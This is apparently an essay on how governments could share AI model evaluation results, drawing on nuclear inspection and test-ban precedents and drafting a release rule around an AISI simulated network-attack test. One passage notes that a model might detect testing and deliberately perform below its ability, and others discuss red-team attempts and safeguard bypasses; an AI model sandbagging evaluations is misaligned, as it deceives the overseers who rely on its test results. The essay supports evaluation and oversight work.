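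The European Union has firmer rules. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain this way. They may, but need not, exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an arrangement guarantees adequate confidentiality. The Act also gives EU countries no general right to the Commission's test results comparable to the one the test-ban treaty gives its parties.

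The agreement between the United States and China concerns accidents. After their summit in September 2026, the two governments announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, they had not specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that they were still developing it in mid-November.

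The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Best practices cover how to test, so the two governments could exchange them without revealing any results.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Duty to give other states test results |
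|---|---|---|
| AISI's agreements with developers | Voluntary access to models | None |
| UK–Canada and UK–Norway | Information on risks and capabilities, in general terms | None announced |
| International network of institutes | Joint tests and guidance on methods | None announced |
| EU AI Act | Information and tests the Commission can require | None towards states outside the EU |
| US–China dialogue and channel | Warnings of serious incidents; testing practice | None announced |

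Even a duty to warn would need some preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments must first require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). The United States took a step towards requiring such reports on 9 October, when President Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents. Triolo also thought whether the channel survived would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

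### Permission to test an unreleased model

Testing an unreleased model resembles a safeguards inspection because the evaluator, like the inspector, needs to be given access. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving AISI access. This was the first time AISI had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

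Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, which the companies had launched on 22 September (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). The administration had withdrawn the request by 11 October, according to a newspaper report cited in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

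AISI was soon testing new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said he was confident of continued access, but warned that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" should be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

AISI is in a weaker position than the IAEA because developers can legally refuse the institute access. When AISI had no access to Anthropic's latest model, its director, Henry de Zoete, could only acknowledge this in a letter to a parliamentary committee.

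Dependence on goodwill could also affect what evaluators publish, since a developer that disliked a report could decline to submit its next model. Nothing suggests this happened in September. But an institute that needs the cooperation of the same few companies every month has a reason to avoid offending them, much as the IAEA has a reason to keep what cooperation it still gets from Iran.

### Who can refuse?

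The IAEA deals with a nuclear company through its government. AI evaluators mostly deal directly with AI companies, but the companies' home governments may also claim a say.

It can be hard to tell whether a company or a government refused access to a model, as with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to certain US organizations. The White House's request for government review became public about three weeks after the launch, and a US official then described reviewing models first as standing policy for "every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic may have followed that policy or made its own commercial decision, so a British official who wanted to appeal would not have known whether to ask the company or the US government.

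The US government had already made similar claims. In June it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners it had approved, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described as the first request of its kind. The government also temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models that month. CNBC later reported that companies needed government approval for their lists of early-access partners. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

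One reason the US official gave for going first was that the government wanted to secure American systems before foreign partners received the models. This reason deserves some weight, because a model that can find weaknesses in software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them. But it no longer applies once the government has fixed those systems. The official's other reason, that "they're American companies", has no time limit and could justify a permanent veto.

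All these claims concern access to models. Extending them to test results would be a small step, since a government with the authority to decide who tests a model can require the tester to keep the results secret. The evaluator's own government might also want to withhold a result, such as a new way to break into common software that its intelligence services would like to use. The IAEA doesn't have this motive because it has no intelligence service.

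### Testing models that anyone can use

Once a model is public, other states can test it without asking anyone. The AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Both are open-weight, so anyone can download the files needed to run them. AISI found that they performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the Chinese government doubts the finding, it can run its own tests on the same files.

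Testing an open-weight model is somewhat like recording an underground explosion from another country, but it has the advantage that a laboratory with a copy of the model can repeat a test as often as it likes. An explosion happens only once, and seismologists can argue for years over a faint signal from it.

Closed models are harder to test from outside. The public can use them only through the developer's service, so a foreign tester is testing the service's safeguards along with the model and may not be able to tell which of them caused a refusal. The developer can also change the model, block the tester's account or withdraw the product. A later test under the same product name might then give a different result even though the earlier test was sound.

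CTBTO members also work from the same recordings, whereas AI institutes that test separately each produce their own data using their own questions. OpenAI and Anthropic have complained that the British and American institutes use different methods, according to Raconteur. If two governments disagree about a model, they may first have to find out whether they tested the same thing. The network's guidance on good practice should help, though members would still need to share their questions with one another.

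### What there is to keep secret

Safeguards rules mainly protect the inspected state and its companies. An AI evaluation result can contain secrets that belong to several parties:

- Details of the model and its safeguards belong to the developer. A rival could copy them, and an attacker could use a description of a safeguard to get around it.
- Test items belong to the evaluator and lose their value once developers know them. A developer could train a model on the questions, deliberately or by collecting them from the internet, and the model would then score well without being any safer or more capable.
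- Dangerous outputs, such as a working cyberattack or advice on making a pathogen, could harm people who had no part in the test. The developer's consent would not make them safe to publish.

Disclosing how a test works does less harm in nuclear monitoring than in AI evaluation. An operator who knows how inspectors weigh a cylinder or wipe a surface still has to falsify the weight or remove every particle, and a country that knows where the seismometers are still can't stop an explosion from shaking the ground. An AI test loses much of its usefulness once the developer has seen the questions, so even a friendly government could spoil one by passing them to its own companies.

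Dangerous model outputs resemble weapon designs, which inspectors must also keep from spreading. Unlike inspectors, evaluators create the dangerous material through their own tests. If a model writes a working attack during a test, the evaluators' computers then hold a new weapon, and sharing the full transcript with 40 governments would give each of them a copy.

AI evaluators have no international confidentiality regime comparable to the IAEA's. A report from RUSI, a British defence think tank, found no common framework for granting or revoking outside evaluators' access to models, and no standard way of managing their login credentials, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. Someone who stole an evaluator's login might get the model itself, which would be worse than a leaked report.

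### How long a result stays useful

The IAEA's quarterly reports suit uranium because it changes little in three months unless someone enriches it. In September 2026, AI developers released several of their strongest models within three weeks of one another, so a quarterly report could describe models that customers had already replaced.

The dispute over AISI's access shows why delays matter. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which would hardly matter in a quarterly cycle. But by 11 October the models launched on 22 September had been on sale for 19 days, so it was too late to find faults in them before the public could.

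Old results can still be useful. Businesses may keep using an older model because it is cheaper or already built into their software, and an open-weight model stays available as long as someone has a copy. A series of results also shows how fast capabilities are growing. The AI Security Institute could not have produced its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends across its evaluations, if it had thrown away results for outdated models.

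AISI's comparison of open and closed models also gives a rough idea of how long a finding about cyber capabilities needs protection. If downloadable models catch up in four to seven months, anyone will be able to examine a similar capability by then, and criminals will be able to use it. Until then, a confidential warning would give other governments time to repair their defences. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the warning period is getting shorter. Test questions can need protection for longer, because a good one can remain useful for many generations of models if nobody leaks it.

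### What a failed test shows

If evaluators fail to make a model do something dangerous, the model may be unable to do it, or they may not have found the right way to ask. A CTBTO finding of no explosion leaves the same kind of doubt, but AI tests have no equivalent of the 500-tonne figure that marks the CTBTO's detection limit.

Part of the problem is the number of attempts. If a model gives way with probability *p* on each attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. AISI's totals for the 22 unnamed models come to about one harmful behaviour for every 29 attempts. At that rate, the chance of missing the weakness entirely would be:

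- 50 attempts: (28/29)^50 = 17%
- 100 attempts: (28/29)^100 = 3%

Real attempts are not independent, and some tasks and models are much easier to exploit than others, so the average is only an illustration.

By the same formula, 100 failures in a row do not rule out a success rate of up to about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With a 3% success rate, someone who made 1,000 attempts would succeed about 30 times.

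More attempts reduce this uncertainty, but only for the methods the evaluators used. A user might later find a better prompt or connect the model to better software. The model might also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. Seismologists can estimate how much a cavity would muffle an explosion, but nobody has a comparable formula for how much a better prompt would improve a model's performance.

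Successful attempts are much more informative than failed ones. If a model breaks into a simulated company network during a test, it has that ability, at least under those conditions, and a second government can check the transcript without repeating the test. So governments can share positive results with more confidence than negative ones, although positive results are usually more dangerous to share.

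### What published proposals take from nuclear verification

The comparison with the IAEA has been common in writing on AI governance for several years. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Maas and Villalobos found seven models for international AI institutions in the literature in 2023, with the IAEA among the most frequent examples. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concluded that many of the ideal technical tools for checking such agreements did not yet exist, but that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, could often make up for their absence.

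*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows a distinction from nuclear safeguards. The IAEA checks that a state's declarations are both correct (the declared material is really there) and complete (the state has left nothing out). An evaluation of a declared AI model can show only whether the developer described that model correctly, so it can't detect a stronger model that the developer uses internally and never submits. Finding that model requires other evidence, such as records of how the developer used its chips.

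The same paper notes that when the IAEA gets an ambiguous result, it commonly has the facility's material counted again, which is slow and expensive. AI evaluators can often repeat a test cheaply if they still have access to the same version of the model.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends trial inspections of data centres. It suggests that inspectors might look only at randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring equipment. This resembles managed access, because the inspectors answer one question and learn little else about the business. The paper suggests that an international AI agency could eventually grow out of the network of government institutes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the IAEA and the chemical weapons organization as the strongest precedents for a system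 with binding obligations and inspections.

These proposals are mainly about checking whether states obey limits on developing AI, and they would be much more intrusive than an agreement to share test results. They also draw more on the IAEA's inspections than on anything like the CTBTO's shared recordings. According to the 2025 proposal for data-centre inspections, Soviet objections to inspectors held up arms control for years, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence instead. Governments that can't agree on access to unreleased models could similarly begin by comparing their tests of public ones.

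### Objections to the comparison

The most serious objection to the comparison is that AI evaluators have nothing physical to measure. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium without being able to build a bomb. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an inspector checking an AI capability, by contrast, must be as capable as the inspected party. An "IAEA for AI" that ignored this difference would copy the IAEA without the kind of evidence that makes it work.

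One reply is to inspect physical things such as chips and data centres, which is why so many proposals concentrate on them. This answers the objection for future treaties that limit computing power, but not for evaluation results, because a count of chips doesn't reveal what a model can do.

A better reply is that an evaluator needs great skill to be confident that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but much less to confirm one that someone has already demonstrated. The objection is therefore strong against an international body that certifies models as safe, and weaker against one that passes on warnings.

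Unequal resources remain a problem even then. The US testing centre receives about 10 million dollars a year, roughly one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, according to the Associated Press. Most countries have no such institute and could not judge a complicated result if they received one. Burnham has said that he will open AISI's expertise to other countries, which might help them as the CTBTO's free special studies help its small members. But a government that relied on British experts would also have to trust their judgement, and those experts in turn rely on American companies for access.

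*The Open-Weight Paradox* also warns that international bodies struggle to enforce agreements during periods of tension, that diplomacy is slow compared with AI development, and that companies may gain too much influence over their regulators. Enforcement matters less if the only aim is to share results. Governments could avoid diplomatic delays by approving releases in advance, as they did for the CTBTO's tsunami data. Company influence is harder to remove, because AISI needs a developer's goodwill to test a model unless the model is already public or Parliament gives AISI the power to demand access.

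Some governments also fear helping a rival. A detailed evaluation result might reveal to Chinese developers which American methods work, or to American developers which Chinese methods work. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that the modest outcome of the September summit might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. Trump has rejected the idea that AI needs guardrails other than a strong president. These are good reasons to expect Washington and Beijing to exchange few evaluation results soon, but they apply much less to Britain and Canada, or to a warning that describes what a model did without explaining how its developer built it.

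## Writing a release rule for AI evaluation results

Suppose 40 governments have set up an international body to test AI models. The body has just tested an unreleased model and must decide who should learn the results. The illustrative draft rule below assumes that the developer's home government is one of the 40 and that the developer accepted the rule before testing began.

The timing of that acceptance matters because developers negotiate over what evaluators can publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control on 5 October 2026 over what evaluators working inside their offices could publish. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knew decide for themselves what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. A body that started negotiating after it had found something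 alarming would have little to bargain with.

### Who classifies the information?

The IAEA treats everything it learns through safeguards as confidential and lets states request extra protection for particular documents. The CTBTO mostly sorts information by type, so nobody has to judge each recording separately.

The IAEA's method suits secrets that only their owner can recognize, such as a detail of how a safeguard works. Fixed types have the advantage of being set before anyone knows the result, so a developer can't decide afterwards that an embarrassing score is a trade secret.

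Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), an industry proposal written for a group of AI developers, also sorts information by type. General findings and study limitations are public, detailed methods go to trusted experts and governments, and specific weaknesses stay private. Many of these items can move to another tier, though, depending on the result. Moving them is sensible when a result would help someone make a weapon, but it brings back the risk that a developer will hide bad news.

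One remedy is to let someone else challenge the label. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose public, controlled and restricted tiers for evidence in papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Authors would choose a tier, and reviewers could overrule them. The draft does something similar:

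> The body sorts information by type before testing starts. The developer may ask for more protection for a particular item but must give reasons, and the body decides whether to grant it. Extra protection ends after 12 months unless the developer shows that the item is still sensitive.

The time limit would not apply to dangerous outputs or to test questions, which belong to the body. The rule would be failing if developers mostly asked to protect unfavourable results.

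### Who receives what?

The body could follow the IAEA and give members its conclusions and some supporting figures, or follow the CTBTO and give them everything, including transcripts. Full release would let members check the conclusions themselves, but it would also spread the working attacks and test questions in the transcripts.

Under the draft, members receive the figures but not the transcripts. Their experts can read edited transcripts at the body's office but can't take copies. This arrangement is modeled on the IAEA's practice of examining sensitive drawings on the owner's premises.

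| Audience | What it receives | What the body withholds | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The draft report, and transcripts to read at the body's office | The full set of test questions | As soon as the report is ready |
| Home government | The members' report; its regulator may read the full report if it can order the developer to fix a problem | Test questions | With the other members |
| All member states | The verdict, number of attempts, margins of error, test conditions and limits | Attack details, test questions, the developer's secrets | Five working days after the developer |
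| Public | The same verdict in plainer words, with the main conditions and limits | The same, and most technical detail | On the day of release, or after 90 days without the product's name |

The exception for a regulator follows Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes five levels of reporting for licensed private evaluators, from the full record down to a public statement. One level is for companies that build products on a model, which would learn how the model performs in their own setting but not the developer's secrets. An international body could add a level for these companies later.

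Other proposals differ most on how much to tell the public. Charnock, Williams and colleagues' *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for evaluators who work inside a developer to publish detailed reports, including their evidence, at least quarterly. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) calls for companies to announce, at a minimum, whether a model crosses a threshold. Where details are dangerous, government institutes would receive the full results and write public summaries. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is closer to the IAEA's rules, since its inspectors may tell the governing council only what is pertinent to the agreement.

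Members are probably getting too little information if they start paying for their own tests of models the body has already tested, or ask the home government for the "real" report.

### Does consent lapse?

A veto over the findings makes it easier for a developer to agree to testing. In the version Charnock and colleagues describe, the developer can block the findings, though the public still learns that the assessment took place. But the developer would have the most reason to use the veto when the findings were most serious. The IAEA's rules have the same fault if Iran's reading of them is correct.

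Under the CTBTO's rule for outside researchers, silence for five working days counts as approval. This prevents delay but does not help once someone objects, and a developer with a legal department will object. The draft therefore limits the grounds:

> The developer has five working days to correct errors and ask for deletions. To have a passage deleted, it must show that the passage contains a trade secret, a security weakness or someone else's confidential information. A finding is not confidential merely because it is unfavourable. The body decides whether to delete the passage, and states in the report whether any deletion affects the conclusion. If the developer does not reply in time, the text stays as written.

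Some agreements are moving in this direction. When two research groups investigated OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work, according to Charnock and colleagues. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes narrower terms from November. Apollo Research, one of four evaluators OpenAI chose, said OpenAI could request redactions of confidential information, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo also needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, before it publishes anything learned from employees. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that.

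The home government has no veto and gets its report when the other members do. It could still forbid the developer to submit the next model, and no release rule can prevent that. The body should track how often deletions affect a report's conclusions, because frequent cases would mean that developers have too much control. It should also track whether fewer models are being submitted for testing, which might mean that developers have too little control.

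### How soon do members hear?

The IAEA reports on Iran every quarter, which is too slow for AI models. The CTBTO aims to send its members rough lists of detected events within hours, even though these lists contain mistakes. If early AI evaluation results contained a mistake about a named product, it could cost the company a great deal of money.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) is more cautious than either. It recommends that the British and American institutes withhold results from the international network until the model is released, then decide case by case whether to share them. Leaks could help competitors, and developers might stop cooperating. These risks are serious, but members that receive results only after release cannot prepare beforehand.

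The draft uses two speeds:

> Members receive the report when the developer's five days end. If a test shows a danger that members need to prepare for immediately, the body sends them a short warning within 24 hours, after a second evaluator has checked the transcript.

The fast route is only for what the model actually did, because a single checked transcript can establish that. The body should publish how many warnings it later withdrew, since a high number means it is sending them too early. It is sending them too late if members keep learning about dangers from the press.

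### Who hears complaints?

At the IAEA, the Secretariat handles complaints about its own staff. The test-ban treaty would send complaints to a council of governments, which can act against a member but might vote along political lines. The draft borrows instead from the chemical weapons organization:

> A panel of individuals, not government representatives, hears complaints about breaches. It may see any record relevant to the case and may suspend a person's or a member's access to the reading room. Each year it publishes the number of complaints and their outcomes.

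Kalkar and colleagues propose that a separate group of evaluators reconsider technical disputes, and the body should adopt this arrangement. A lawyer who can judge whether someone broke a promise of secrecy may be unable to judge whether a test was sound. Staff also need a confidential way to report a breach by their superiors.

An absence of complaints would not show that the arrangement worked. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) quotes a claim in an IAEA report that no government had ever complained about a disclosure. This was certainly out of date by 2005, when Iran sent its first long letter of complaint. If newspapers quote confidential reports but no member has brought a case to the panel, members probably do not trust the panel.

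### One result, four versions

The test in this example is real, although AISI ran it, not an international body. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

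Ten attempts leave a lot of room for luck. A Wilson interval is a standard estimate of the range in which the true success rate probably lies. If *p* is the share of successes, *n* the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96, the 95% interval is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

- 3 of 10: (0.300 + 0.192 ± 0.343) / 1.384 = 11% to 60%
- 6 of 10: (0.600 + 0.192 ± 0.359) / 1.384 = 31% to 83%

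Both intervals include 50%, so neither result shows whether the model succeeds more than half the time. The two counts also don't establish that the newer version is better, because a gap of at least three successes would appear in about 37% of such comparisons even if both versions were equally good (Fisher's exact test, given nine successes in all). AISI had other evidence of improvement, because the newer version also finished a second simulated network that the earlier one had never finished.

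If the international body had run the April test, the developer would receive the draft report with this note:

> Your model finished 3 of 10 attempts. You may read the transcripts at our office. Please send corrections and requests for deletions, with reasons, within five working days. We will not delete the result itself.

All member states would then receive this:

> The model can carry out a complete attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It finished 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of 32 steps on average. Its true success rate in this test is probably between 11% and 60%, so we do not know whether it is above or below 50%. We told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and results were still improving at that limit. The network had no active defenders or defensive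 software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so we do not know whether it could attack a well-defended network. The model did not finish a second test aimed at industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so we learned little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. These findings apply only to version [number], with [list] safeguards switched on.

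The home government would receive the same text with one addition:

> If your regulator is considering an order to the developer, its staff may read the full report at our office.

On the day of release, the public would read:

> In a test, this model completed a simulated attack on a small company network with no active defenders in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to tell how often the model would succeed, and we do not know how it would perform against a well-defended network. This result applies only to the version we tested and does not certify that the model is safe.

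The members' version has two blanks because AISI's April post gives neither a version number nor the safeguards in force. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask for both in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks. They also ask for the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, an independent party should examine it and add a statement to the report.

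A comparison between models can depend on which version was tested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that sceptics considered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. On AISI's 32-step attack, GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 attempts, which matches the score of the April version of Mythos Preview but is half that of the newer version.

### What "below threshold" would hide

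Suppose the members had agreed to worry about any model that finished this attack in more than half its attempts. (AISI set no such limit.) A body that published only threshold results would have announced in April that the model was "below threshold". That would have misled readers in several ways:

- A model with a true success rate of 50% would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about 17% of the time, so the result could easily be bad luck.
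- Attackers can try again. At a success rate of 30%, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7^5 = 83%. Even at 11%, ten attempts would give a 69% chance.
- The verdict depends on where the members put the line. If they had chosen "finishes the attack at least once", the same result would have been above it.
- In May the verdict would have changed to "above threshold", and readers would have thought that the newer version had become dangerous. It may well be more capable, but the earlier version could already carry out the whole attack.

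The body should therefore have a third verdict, "not settled", and announce "below" or "above" only when the whole interval lies on that side of the threshold. Nine successes in 30 attempts would be enough for "below 50%", since the interval would end at 48%. Sixty in 100 would just be enough for "above 50%". Kalkar and colleagues likewise want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid outcome, partly so that a developer gains nothing by withholding information.

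Some evaluators already withhold results they can't support. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which measures how well AI systems resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, gives each system an overall grade but omits its results for each type of hazard. Its publisher, MLCommons, had decided to release those results only with margins of error, which it could not yet provide. It also treated every disclosure as irreversible.

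Reassuring verdicts also need more published evidence than alarming ones. Vishwarupe and colleagues would not let authors claim that a model is "below threshold" if no outsider can examine the evidence, even in confidence. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts also want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks an ability. This suits the body's needs, because evidence that a model failed at a task is usually safer to publish than evidence that it succeeded.

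### If the members' report leaks within an hour

The IAEA's record suggests that a body reporting AI evaluation results should expect leaks. For example, it might send its April report to members at ten o'clock, three weeks before the model's release, and a news agency might have it by eleven.

The report contains no attack details or test questions, so the most important protection is in place. The developer has also had its five days, so its trade secrets should be out of the text. Journalists may quote "3 of 10" without the margin of error. But the same document includes the warning about undefended networks, and other reporters can correct the mistake once they have the document.

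Under the draft, if the members' report leaked, the body would say nothing for three weeks while the press chose which passages to quote. The body should write the public version at the same time as the members' report and publish it within two hours of a leak. A government could then leak the report to force publication, but it would gain only the earlier release of a text the body was going to publish anyway.

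A leak would still hurt the developer, because competitors would learn about an unreleased product. Thurnherr's objection is strongest here. When a result shows no urgent danger, the body could wait until two weeks before the planned release to send members their report. Members would still have some time to prepare, and a leak would reveal less about the developer's plans.

The 24-hour warning is riskier because it goes out before the developer has checked it. Staff should leave out the product's name unless members need it to protect themselves, and should write the warning assuming that a journalist will read it the same day.

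The complaints panel would probably not find the source of the leak among 40 governments. It could close old accounts and check whether the leak came from the body's own staff, but the rule should not depend on finding the leaker.

### If one member accuses another

Suppose the model is now on sale, and a member announces that its own laboratory ran the same kind of test and the model succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts. The member accuses the developer's home government of letting the company submit a weakened version to the international body.

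Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because with 12 successes in all, two equally capable models would differ by six or more only about 2% of the time. But the accuser may have used a larger budget, better prompts or different safeguards, so it helps that the body has published its own test conditions for comparison. AISI's results were still improving at 100 million tokens, so the budget alone might account for much of the difference.

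The confidentiality rules cover what a member receives from the body, not what it finds out in its own laboratory, so they would not restrain the accuser, and they should not. If the accuser had also quoted the confidential members' report, the home government could complain to the panel about that.

The draft needs two additions. First, it doesn't specify what the body may say in public about a dispute, and the CTBTO's two statements of February 2026 show how confusing an improvised answer can be. The rule should require the same reply whichever side it helps:

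> Within two working days, the body states which version it tested, under what conditions and with what result. It states what its test could not detect. It does not judge whether a government or company acted dishonestly.

The other addition would help to answer the accusation that the company had submitted a different model. Before a test, the developer should give the body a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from its files that changes if anyone alters them. The body could later ask to compare it with the fingerprint of the product on sale. A match would refute the accusation. If the fingerprints differed, the company would have to explain what it had changed, but the difference would not prove fraud, because developers often update models before release.

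Even if the fingerprints matched, there would still be two different results for the same model. The body could offer to repeat the test 100 times under conditions that both governments accepted. It can't force the accuser to reveal its methods, but if the accuser refused, the body could say publicly that nobody could compare the two results.
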